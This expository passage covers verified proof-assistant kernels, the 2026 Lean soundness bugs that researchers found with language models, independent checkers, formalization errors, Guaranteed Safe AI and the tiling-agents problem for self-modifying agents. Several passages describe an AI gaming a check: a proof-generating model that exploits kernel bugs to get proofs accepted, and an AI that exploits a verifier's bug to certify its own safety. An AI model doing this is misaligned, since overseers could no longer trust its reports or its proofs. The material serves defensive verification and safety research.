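Harrison proved only soundness. Benzmüller and Kirchner also proved completeness, using models that Leon Henkin introduced. In a Henkin model, a function type need not contain every function, only enough to give each expression a value. A formula is provable in the inner logic exactly when it is true in all Henkin models. This result does not carry over to models that contain every function, because no program can list all the formulas true in all such models.

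Completeness helps locate the boundary between the tiers, because there is a weaker way to make the individuals infinite. It replaces Dedekind's axiom with the sentences "there are at least 2 individuals", "there are at least 3 individuals" and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these, and they are all true in a large enough finite model. So the whole series is consistent, and plain Isabelle/HOL can prove this without building an infinite model.

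Dedekind's axiom implies every sentence in the series. If the axiom's function *F* never takes the individual *C* as a value, then *C*, *F*(*C*), *F*(*F*(*C*)) and so on are all different. The converse fails. Benzmüller and Kirchner use completeness to obtain a Henkin model that has infinitely many individuals but no function of the required kind, so Dedekind's axiom is false in it. The first tier therefore ends at sentences that have no finite model.

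Completeness also narrows what the universe of sets is needed for. Plain Isabelle/HOL proves that every consistent sentence in a language with countably many symbols has a countable Henkin model. Given that Dedekind's axiom is consistent, it can therefore construct a model of the axiom without the universe, which is needed only to establish that consistency. This does not make a core any safer, since soundness alone keeps out false theorems, but it lets a sceptic see exactly which claim depends on the stronger theory.

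### From the kernel to machine code

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled the two largest gaps in Harrison's proof. They covered the rules for making definitions, and they produced a kernel in CakeML, a dialect of ML with an exact mathematical definition, and proved that it follows the inference system. The theorem therefore applies to a program in a real programming language.

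They also dropped Harrison's axiom *I* and made the existence of a suitable universe of sets an explicit assumption of the theorem. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020) explain in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* that this lets readers see which theorems depend on the universe and avoids adding an axiom to the prover. HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, can construct a suitable universe without an infinite set but not one with an infinite set, which is the same limit as before. Fallenstein and Kumar later reduced the assumption to a standard axiom about large cardinals.

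Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach used this work to study Isabelle, which lets users give one constant different definitions for different types. Such definitions can refer to each other in a circle, so the kernel has to check that unfolding them always stops. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu had already published a consistency proof for this system. While mechanizing that proof, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach found two fixable mistakes about variable names and substitution. They did not produce a verified kernel, which would also require verifying the algorithm that checks for circles.

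A verified kernel still needs a compiler. According to the CakeML project, its latest compiler goes through eight intermediate languages and produces machine code for six processor architectures. Its developers verified it in HOL4. *Candle* (2025) presents a prover of the same name, a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its main theorem states that every fact the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. HOL Light users write new proof procedures during a session, and Candle compiles them as they are entered, so the compiler is part of the running program and the theorem has to hold whatever code users type in.

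Milawa is a prover in the style of NQTHM, with a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. Davis and Myreen proved in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015) that its logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that a Lisp system called Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. Together, these results show that when Milawa runs on Jitawa, every statement it reports as proved is true. Davis and Myreen built Jitawa because ordinary Lisp and OCaml systems, with 15 to 50 megabytes of source code, are far too large to verify. Jitawa is 8,200 lines of verified machine code, including a compiler and a memory manager.

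The program people use to find proofs in Milawa is deliberately left out of the soundness proof. It lets them skip proofs and add any axiom. When they finish, it writes out a complete proof for the verified system to check.

Milawa can also replace its own proof checker. The original checker accepts only very small steps. When Milawa starts up, it replaces the checker ten times, each time with one that accepts larger steps, such as a whole series of rewrites. Before each replacement, the current checker has to accept a proof that any formula the new checker accepts is provable in the original calculus. Löb's theorem doesn't block this proof, because the proof shows only that the formulas are *provable*.

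Milawa still has to go from "this formula is provable" to accepting the formula, and its own rules can't justify that step. The kernel permits the step, and Davis and Myreen justify it in HOL4. Because Milawa's logic is sound, what it has proved about the new checker is true. Every formula that the new checker accepts therefore has a proof in the original calculus, and so is true.

| | Harrison's proof | Candle | Milawa |
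|---|---|---|---|
| Proved in | HOL Light | HOL4 | HOL4 |
| Lowest level covered | A transcription of the OCaml kernel | Machine code | x86 machine code |
| Assumption about sets | None without infinity; axiom *I* with it | A universe with an infinite set | None, because Milawa's objects are all finite |
| Still trusted | HOL Light, the transcription, OCaml, the rules for definitions, the hardware | HOL4, the mathematical description of the processor, the hardware | HOL4, the description of the processor, a 200-line C program that allocates memory, the operating system, the hardware |

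### Lean, Rocq and Metamath Zero

Soundness is harder to prove for Lean and Rocq because their kernels evaluate expressions to decide whether two types are the same, and the proof has to show that these evaluations always give the right answer.

In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that Lean 3's calculus is consistent relative to ZFC with additional axioms for inaccessible cardinals. The axioms are needed because each universe level in Lean requires a larger universe of sets to model it. Carneiro (2024) explains in *Lean4Lean* that the proof doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, because its kernel has new features, including nested inductive types. Nobody had reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but Lean 4 introduced some.

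Lean4Lean is a complete checker for Lean 4, written in Lean. It can check all of mathlib and runs between 20 and 50 percent slower than the C++ kernel, so it is already useful for double-checking proofs. Lean is also a language for proofs, so Carneiro could begin to verify the checker in Lean itself. By 2024 he had proved several basic facts about Lean's calculus. For instance, typing stays correct when a variable is replaced with an expression of the same type, or when unused variables are added.

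Carneiro's 2019 work contained a proof that an expression's type is unique, up to the equality that the kernel tests, but he later found an error in it. He had sorted typing arguments into numbered layers and assumed that substituting an expression from layer *j* into one from layer *i* gives a result in a layer no higher than the larger of *i* and *j*. The result's layer can be as high as *i* + *j*. Carneiro still thinks that types are unique, but he had not proved it. The consistency proof still holds because it can be done without this fact, but the proof that the checker is correct needs it in some form.

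Benzmüller and Kirchner wrote in 2026 that the theory of Lean's definitional equality was still being settled. They also wrote that Lean has no equivalent of their first tier, because every universe level contains the whole numbers, which rules out finite models. Lean has a working second checker and a consistency proof for an earlier version of its calculus, but no theorem yet connects the two.

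MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is further along. Its developers have formalized most of Rocq's calculus in Rocq and proved that a checker for it is correct if the calculus is normalizing, meaning that evaluating a well-typed expression always stops. They assume normalization as an axiom. The checker needs it because it compares types by evaluating them, and Rocq accepts only functions that terminate. Normalization would also imply consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't be proved in Rocq for the full calculus unless Rocq is inconsistent.

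Carneiro designed Metamath Zero with a more limited theorem in mind. In 2019 he set out to have its checker verify its own binary file, using only the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Because the axioms are in the statement file, the kernel has none of its own that could be false. The theorem just has to state that the checker accepts a file only if its proofs follow from the axioms given. Peano arithmetic can in principle prove this without proving any axioms consistent, even if a user writes the axioms of ZFC in the statement file. The verified checker was unfinished in 2019, although Carneiro had completed the description of the processor and the few Linux operations it needs.

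### Whether a faulty prover could certify itself

The obvious objection to Harrison's proof is that a bug in HOL Light might have let through an invalid proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Carneiro makes the general point that anyone who uses prover A to verify prover B has to trust A, even if A and B are the same program.

Harrison thinks a bug that nobody had noticed in any other work is unlikely to affect this one proof. That is reasonable for a proof that a person plans and understands, because a false step would probably show up as a gap in the argument. It is less reassuring when a program searches for anything the kernel will accept, since the search can find a bug by accident. Benzmüller and Kirchner used Anthropic's Claude to help draft their proof scripts, but they reviewed all of them and the overall argument is their own, so Harrison's reply is still somewhat convincing in their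 case.

His other reply is stronger. HOL Light can record its proofs in a form that Isabelle/HOL can check, and Isabelle/HOL's code is organized very differently. Hales reports that the correctness proof also passed in HOL Zero and HOL4, and concludes that the danger of self-justification is now minimal. This seems right for bugs in code, because the same false step would have to get past several separately written kernels. But these systems have similar logics, so rechecking gives little protection against an error in the logic. It gives none against a mistake in the definition of "sound", because every system would be using the same definition.

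Davis and Myreen avoid the circle by verifying Milawa in HOL4, but their readers then have to trust HOL4. Someone could verify HOL4 in another prover, and so on. Each step makes an undetected error less likely, but the series has to stop at some program that people trust for other reasons.

The seriousness of the objection also depends on what one doubts. A proof in HOL with an extra axiom can't help someone who doubts that HOL is consistent, because an inconsistent HOL would prove the same thing. But most people who use HOL Light trust its calculus and worry about slips in the code, such as forgetting to rename a variable. For them, a verification is an ordinary proof about a program, and it matters little that the program is a prover.

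Carneiro's answer is to make the trusted part small enough for people to inspect. In Metamath Zero, this would be the checker's binary file and the statement of the theorem about it. The statement is still long, with more than 1,600 lines on Peano arithmetic, the processor, the file format and the operating system before it describes what a correct checker does. That is about four times the length of HOL Light's kernel, although someone who reads only that kernel still has to trust the OCaml compiler.

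## Errors found in proof-checking cores, and errors no core can catch

In 2026, researchers used language models to search the kernels of proof assistants for bugs. They usually looked for a proof of False that the kernel would accept, since accepting one shows that the kernel is unsound. They found bugs in Rocq, Lean, and several independent checkers for Lean.

### What the searches found

In March, Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in several kernels. It produced seven in Rocq, three across two independent Lean checkers, and none in Lean's official kernel, though at least one was found there later. These counts can't be used to rank the kernels, because the model had more expert hints for some systems than for others.

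On 22 July, Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel checked ordinary definitions for free variables but not the definitions of opaque constants, which Lean hides from later proofs. HOL Light's rule for definitions has a similar condition on free variables. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel.

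Three days later Ramana Kumar, who had earlier helped to verify a kernel for HOL, published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted as complete. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

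This bug was in the code for nested inductive types. The kernel replaces the nested part with an auxiliary type it generates, then checks that type. A parameter that the constructors never used disappeared in the replacement, so the kernel never checked that it was well-typed. Lean's front end, which translates what users type, does make this check, so only a program that sent its declaration directly to the kernel could exploit the bug. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rated it medium severity.

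Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The first of the three new definite bugs was in the module system, which controls what one file can access from another. In the second, the kernel failed to detect that some universe-level expressions can turn out to mean Prop. The third let users choose names that clashed with those the kernel generates for nested types. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released on 21 August, tightened the rules for inductive declarations again.

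In September, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

- The kernel's equality test never wrongly says yes, but it misses some equalities. It may confirm that *A* equals *B* and that *B* equals *C*, and still fail on *A* and *C*. The kernel stored its successes in a way that linked *A* to *C* automatically, so its answer could depend on which comparisons it had made before.
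- When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it was not. It then skipped a restriction on extracting data from proofs.
- Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for running programs, counts the references to each object. It did not guard against the counter overflowing, which could corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free RAM.

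All three required specially constructed input, so they mainly concern people who check proofs from sources they don't trust.

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published that month exploited a mismatch in Lean's library and did not involve the kernel. Lean has a logical definition of each library function, for use in proofs, and often a faster compiled version. For one function that extracts part of a string, the two gave different results when the starting position was extremely large. A proof that used both could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything. Such a proof has to run compiled code, so it depends on an extra axiom, which appears when a user asks Lean to list the theorem's axioms.

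### Which changes would have prevented them

None of these Lean bugs was in the calculus. The developers describe the Collatz bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's meta-theory. The table compares six of the bugs with the three remedies from earlier sections.

| Missing check or error | Place | Would a paradox-resistant logic have helped? | A smaller kernel? | A verified kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
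| Free variables in opaque definitions | Kernel code | No | Probably not, because any kernel with definitions needs this check | Yes |
| Unused parameter of a nested type | Kernel code | No | Yes, with nested types translated outside the kernel | Yes, if the proof covered nested types |
| Equality answers that depended on order | Kernel code | No | Yes, with no stored comparisons | Yes |
| Unclear cases treated as "not a proposition" | Kernel code | No | Yes, with a calculus that does not need the distinction | Yes |
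| Overflowing reference counter | Runtime | No | No | Only if the proof extended to machine code |
| Two versions of a string function | Surrounding tools | Partly | No | No |

A logic without explosion limits what follows from a proof of False, but a kernel that accepts a badly typed term may accept it directly as a proof of whatever the attacker wants, without any contradiction. Logics that restrict contraction would also give the kernel more to check, since it would have to track how often a proof uses each assumption.

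The string bug is the best case for a logic that blocks explosion, because Trail of Bits used explosion to derive Fermat's Last Theorem from a false equation between strings. But the false equation would still be a theorem in such a logic. Taking the length of both sides gives an equation between 0 and some other number, so ordinary substitution would still lead to a false theorem in arithmetic.

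The case for smaller kernels is much stronger. Three of the four kernel bugs in the table were in features that HOL Light either lacks or handles outside its kernel, as we would expect from Paulson's argument.

Verification would have caught all four errors if the proof had covered the code that contained them. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's partly verified checker, had the Collatz bug too, because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel. A soundness proof must also cover the runtime, as Candle's does, to rule out errors like the overflowing counter.

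### Checking the same proof in several ways

Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user or exploit bugs. A language model trained to produce proofs that the kernel accepts does not clearly fit either category. Perhaps nobody intends it to cheat, but exploiting a kernel bug is one way to get a proof accepted, and a long enough search could find such a bug. It is safer to check the model's proofs as if they were malicious.

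For such proofs the developers provide a tool, described in Lean FRO's *Comparator*. The person who wants a theorem proved writes a challenge file containing the statement, with a gap where the proof should be. The solver returns a solution file. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can read or change, and exports the result as data.
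2. It confirms that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both exports.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It gives the exported solution to Lean's kernel in a process where no code from the solution is running. Users can also have it run nanoda as a second checker.

Comparator stops Hulin's exploit, which needed to run next to the kernel. With the usual three axioms permitted, it also rejects the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on the string bug. It did not stop the Collatz disproof, because the bad declaration was part of the exported data. Of the five definite soundness bugs in the August list, the bug behind the Collatz disproof and the universe-level bug could both get past Comparator when it used only Lean's kernel.

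A second checker is the main defence against such bugs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing one, describes the task as "not an afternoon project" but possible for an amateur.

In February, Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of tests. By late November the site listed 36 entries, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and x86 assembly, although several are versions of the same program. The test suite then had 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is allowed. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, because accepting an invalid proof is the dangerous kind of mistake.

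Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel passed all 247 tests that have a required answer. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. One test, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, comes from the Collatz bug, and an official kernel from before the fix fails it. Many tests come from past bugs like this, so a perfect score mostly shows that a checker avoids known mistakes.

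### Why two checkers can fail together

If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in a million, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one bad proof in a trillion. There are several reasons not to rely on that figure.

Some checkers share code or a design. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean derives from the C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Programmers can also make the same mistake separately. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof from September that exploited the unclear cases about propositions, although its code is independent. Checkers may also depend on the same components. The overflowing counter threatened only kernels that use Lean's runtime, which include checkers written in Lean. Lean 4.34.0 requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound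 in rare cases.

The Collatz disproof got past two checkers by combining two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one expression. A week-old version of Nanoda did inspect it, but a bug made it accept the expression. A single proof rarely triggers independent bugs in two checkers by chance, but someone looking for a proof that both accept can trigger them deliberately. Pollack's confidence that independent platforms would not err in the same way is therefore reasonable for accidental errors, but much less so when an adversary is trying to exploit the checkers.

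Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof, so the second checker was still useful. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advises anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update both programs.

Translating proofs into a simpler logic provides a more distinct kind of check. *Lean4Less* (Vaishnav, 2025) translates Lean to smaller theories. A translation of this kind can write out a proof that two types are equal where Lean's kernel would use a built-in rule, so the receiving checker needs fewer rules. *Translating Proofs from Lean to Dedukti* (Vaishnav, 2026) takes Lean proofs to Dedukti, a checker designed to host many different logics. A bug in translating a proof normally makes the receiving checker reject it, but a bug in translating the statement is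 worse because the checker may then accept a correct proof of a different statement.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A formalization error is a gap between the statement a kernel checked and the claim people take it to express. The documentation for Comparator gives this example. Suppose someone wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and challenges others to define a proposition *X* and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if *X* does. The intended answer is to define *X* as True or False and give a proof, which would settle the problem.

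A solver can instead define *X* as the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem then becomes "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds", which takes one step to prove. The proof is correct, and every sound kernel should accept it. Asking for a proof of "the Riemann hypothesis or its negation" would be no better, because "*P* or not *P*" follows from Lean's usual axioms for every proposition *P*. Comparator's developers therefore require any solution that fills in a definition to be checked further, possibly by a person.

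Less obvious errors are common even in carefully used collections. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems with formal versions in Lean. That figure includes simplifications as well as outright mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often a proof would be worthless. It also comes from short competition problems, so the rate for research mathematics may differ.

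The risk depends much more on the statement than on the proof. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic set Claude to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and it worked largely autonomously. The finished proof runs to 13 million lines. The final theorem depends on 29,511 others, and a later recheck covered all of them. Nobody is likely to read the whole proof, but the theorem itself concerns only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check in a few minutes that the Lean statement matches what Fermat meant.

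In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check the whole argument for those results, but for the formalized ones they can rely on the kernel to check the argument and concentrate on the statement, which may still be hard. The release includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects, CM abelian varieties. Stating this result formally takes many layers of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem says. An outside group should also recheck the formal proofs with current, independent checkers, since OpenAI's own models had found ways to prove False in Lean a month earlier.

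### From proofs about programs to guarantees about the world

Statements about software are harder to get right than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they have to describe everything the program should do. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and Lean proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that copied the data without shrinking it would also satisfy this theorem.

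*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of this program. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing would indicate the code was verified, then had Claude attack it with malformed files. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the attack found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which miscalculated how much memory to reserve for an extremely large request. The attack also crashed the program with a tiny archive labeled as containing exabytes of data. The archive reader relied on that figure without checking it, and nobody had proved anything about the reader.

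Some researchers want similar guarantees for what an AI does outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set a limit on the probability of harm instead of showing that harm is impossible.

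Suppose an AI controls the drain of a 100-unit water tank. In the world model, at most 5 units flow in each minute and the open drain removes 8. The AI checks the level once a minute and opens the drain for the next minute if the level is above 80. The specification is that the tank never overflows.

If the level is 80 or less, it can reach at most 85 by the next check. If it is above 80, it falls by at least 3. A tank that starts at 85 or below therefore never goes above 85, and any kernel could check the proof. But if a storm brings in 12 units a minute, the level rises by 4 each minute even with the drain open, and the tank overflows. The proof is still correct, but it only covers smaller inflows.

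The method is still useful here because it makes the assumption about inflow explicit, so engineers can compare it with rainfall records and install a larger drain if necessary. The corresponding assumptions are much harder to identify for an AI that advises millions of people, since the world model would have to predict how they react. The specification would also need a mathematical definition of harm. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about AI in the physical world can at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Giving the guarantee as a probability doesn't fully answer this objection, because the probability is also calculated from the world model.

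The verifier also has the weaknesses of other cores. If a capable AI writes the proof of its own safety, it could exploit a bug in the kernel. This problem seems more manageable than the other two because developers can fix kernels and add checkers, whereas no kernel can detect that a world model leaves out storms.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to pursue the proposal through a programme called Safeguarded AI, under Dalrymple's direction. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a planned second phase of the programme's machine-learning work and put more emphasis on mathematical tools. Dalrymple told the Guardian in January 2026 that, given the economic pressure, the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems would probably not arrive in time, and that the next best option was to control and limit the harm.

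Software remains the most promising application of formal verification because a programming language, unlike the weather, can be defined exactly. But existing code is often written in ways that make proofs difficult. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* quotes a user of Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, who had stated a theorem in an unnecessarily awkward way. Instead of restating it, the system spent more than 24 hours on an almost hopeless proof.

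## Agents that must trust successors who reason as they do

A core that checks an AI's rewrites of itself has to judge programs whose later decisions will be based on proofs that nobody has found yet. Researchers call this the tiling agents problem, because they want a good property to repeat from one version to the next, as tiles repeat across a floor. In Abram Demski's *Seeking collaborators*, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent and a successor that both have them are guaranteed to keep them through self-modification. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that people face a similar question when deciding whether to trust an AI's decisions.

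### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the logical version of the problem in 2013. Their agent reasons in a theory *T* and takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor may be faster or better informed, so the agent can't work out in advance what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the agent to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons, which they call the Vingean principle. The agent would like to argue as follows:

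1. If the successor takes an action *b*, then *T* proves that *b* is safe (from the successor's code).
2. If *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe (reflection principle).
3. So any action the successor takes is safe (lines 1 and 2).
4. So building the successor is safe (line 3).

*T* can prove line 1, which only describes what the successor's program does. But by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove line 2 for a particular *b* only if it already proves that *b* is safe. To use line 2 for every *b*, *T* would have to prove that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The agent therefore acts on *T*'s proofs but can't approve a successor that does the same, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

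*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that the difficulty remains when the agent is uncertain about its environment. The paper's agent has the suggester-verifier design that Kumar describes, plus a fallback policy, such as doing nothing. The agent takes a suggested action only if it receives a valid proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

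To approve a successor with the same design, this agent must assume that the action installs the successor and that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own. Both assumptions about the environment may well be true and provable. The agent also needs the reflection principle for the successor's theory. But if both agents use the same theory, Löb's theorem implies that the theory proves every action to be at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy possible.

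### The chocolate problem

The forum user cousin_it gives a much simpler version of the problem in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program *X* is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program *Y*, whose source code it can read, as its successor. *X* is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise *X* is a loser. To keep computing time out of the problem, *X* can use an oracle to check whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves any given statement.

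The programs below all say yes to chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept. The table assumes that PA is sound.

| *X* accepts *Y* if | Does *X* accept itself? | Does *X* accept every program that PA proves to be a winner? | Is *X* a winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | No | No | Yes |
| *Y* has the same code as *X* | Yes | No | Yes |
| PA proves "*Y* is a winner" | No | Yes | Yes |
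| PA proves "if *X* is a winner, then *Y* is a winner" | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA proves "*Y* can't lose in fewer steps than *X*" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The obvious rule is to accept *Y* if PA proves that *Y* is a winner. *Working through a small tiling result* (James Payor, 2025) explains why a program *X* with this rule rejects itself. Suppose PA proved that *X* is a winner. PA would then prove, for every *Y*, that if *X* accepts *Y*, then *Y* is a winner. Given *X*'s rule, this means "if PA proves that *Y* is a winner, then *Y* is a winner". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that even a *Y* that refuses chocolate is a winner, which is false. A sound PA therefore can't prove that *X* is a winner.

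Critch's FairBots cooperate because Löb's theorem supplies the proof each of them is looking for. cousin_it tries to use the theorem the same way here, with a program *X* that accepts *Y* if PA proves "if *X* is a winner, then *Y* is a winner". *X* accepts itself, since the statement is then trivial. But PA can also prove the following for any *Y*:

1. If *X* accepts *Y* and *X* is a winner, then *Y* is a winner (definition of a winner).
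2. If PA proves "if *X* is a winner, then *Y* is a winner", then if *X* is a winner, *Y* is a winner (line 1 and *X*'s rule).
3. If *X* is a winner, then *Y* is a winner (line 2 and Löb's theorem).

*X* then follows its rule and accepts *Y*. The argument does not depend on what *Y* does, so *X* accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate, and is therefore a loser.

The version that works counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. *X* accepts *Y* if PA proves, for every *n*, that if *X* can't lose in *n* steps, then *Y* can't either. *X* still accepts itself, because that statement is trivial when *Y* is *X*. If PA is sound, *X* is a winner. It accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. No successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so *X* can't lose in two. Its successors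 then can't lose in two steps, so *X* can't lose in three, and so on.

Löb's theorem doesn't undermine this version. If *X* accepts *Y* and can't lose in *n* + 1 steps, it follows only that *Y* can't lose in *n* steps, whereas the theorem would require the same number of steps for both.

According to cousin_it, Wei suggested another rule by email, under which PA must prove that *Y* always says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that *X* accepts. cousin_it found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Wei's rejects, so the two rules are not equivalent.

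### Payor's change

Payor keeps the obvious rule and changes what the program has to prove. In the original problem, a program is good if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only good successors. Payor calls a program good if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good, in the same new sense. *X* then accepts *Y* if *T* proves that *Y* is good. To accept itself, *X* needs a proof of this statement:

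$$\text{for every } Y:\quad \Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y) \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\mathrm{good}(Y)$$

The left side means that *X* accepts *Y*, and the right side is the condition that the new definition requires *Y* to meet. The two sides are identical, so the proof is trivial. Under the old definition, the right side had no □, which made the statement the reflection principle.

Payor also shows that the new program accepts the old program and everything the old program accepted. One commenter worried that the new, self-referential definition might have many solutions, so that programs using different ones would reject each other. They withdrew the objection after noticing that Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

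The guarantee now comes from outside the system. Someone who believes that *T* is sound can infer at each step of the chain that a provably good program is good, and so conclude that every program in the chain says yes to chocolate. *X* can't draw this conclusion itself. It can prove only that it is provable that its successors say yes to chocolate, that it is provably provable that their successors do, and so on. This is enough if the designers trust *T* and want a safe chain, but it doesn't help an agent that has to compare the actual results of two actions, as the agent with a fallback does.

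The change is also brittle. If a successor accepts *Y* when *T* proves that a proof of "*Y* is good" exists, without having that proof, *X* would have to prove □□good(*Y*) → □good(*Y*) to approve the successor. This is again the reflection principle, now applied to □good(*Y*). Payor calls the change "quite problem-specific" and says that someone suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

### Theories that trust weaker versions of themselves

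Other workarounds change the theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories that starts with ZFC as *T*₀. Each later theory *T*ₙ₊₁ adds to *T*ₙ the reflection principle for *T*ₙ. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC is compatible with the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, because *T*₇ includes the reflection principle for *T*₆. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₅, and so on down to *T*₀, which can't approve any successor by this argument. The agent can therefore rewrite itself seven times, each time with a weaker theory. Starting at *T*<sub>1,000,000</sub> would allow more rewrites, but the agent would still reach *T*₀ eventually if it kept rewriting itself.

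Fallenstein and Kumar built one rung of such a ladder in the theorem prover HOL4. They assume that a large cardinal exists, and use it to construct a model of HOL inside HOL. For a given statement φ, their program then does the following:

1. It writes φ as a formula of inner HOL.
2. It proves in outer HOL that this formula is true in the model exactly when φ holds. For this it has to match each constant and type in φ with an inner counterpart, including those that users have defined.
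3. It applies the soundness theorem for inner HOL. If inner HOL proves the formula, the formula is true in the model, so φ holds.

The result is the reflection principle for φ, as a theorem checked by HOL4's own kernel. It doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because outer HOL uses the large cardinal and inner HOL doesn't. An agent that relied on this method would therefore still lose strength with each successor. The proof shows, however, that the reflection step works in a real prover with user-defined types, and any design of this kind would need the translation between the two levels.

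Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" avoids the loss of strength by letting every agent use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that it never specifies, and this weakened reflection principle:

$$\kappa > 0 \;\wedge\; \Box\,\varphi(\kappa) \;\rightarrow\; \varphi(\kappa-1)$$

If the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the same statement holds for κ − 1. Suppose each agent acts only when it proves that the action is safe for κ steps. The agent then knows that whatever its successor does will be safe for at least κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, so the plan is safe for κ steps, and the agent can approve it.

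This principle doesn't lead to a contradiction. If κ is 0, the principle is true because its condition fails. If every theorem holds when κ is *n*, the principle is also true when κ is *n* + 1, since it then asserts only that theorems hold at *n*. By induction, all the theorems hold for every value of κ.

But the possible values of κ include 0, so an agent can never prove that κ is at least 1, and "safe for κ steps" might mean safe for zero steps. We can't fix this by adding the axiom that κ is greater than 10. The theory would then prove that κ > 10, and the weakened principle would give κ − 1 > 10, so κ > 11. The same step gives κ > 12, and so on. The theory can prove that this never ends, so it would prove that κ is greater than every number, including κ itself. People outside the system can choose any value of κ when they interpret the theorems, but the agent can't, which is a problem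 if its task requires planning for a definite period, such as keeping a reactor cool for ten years.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper also describes model polymorphism, a related technique that requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Their basic reflection principle requires only one large cardinal.

### The procrastination paradox

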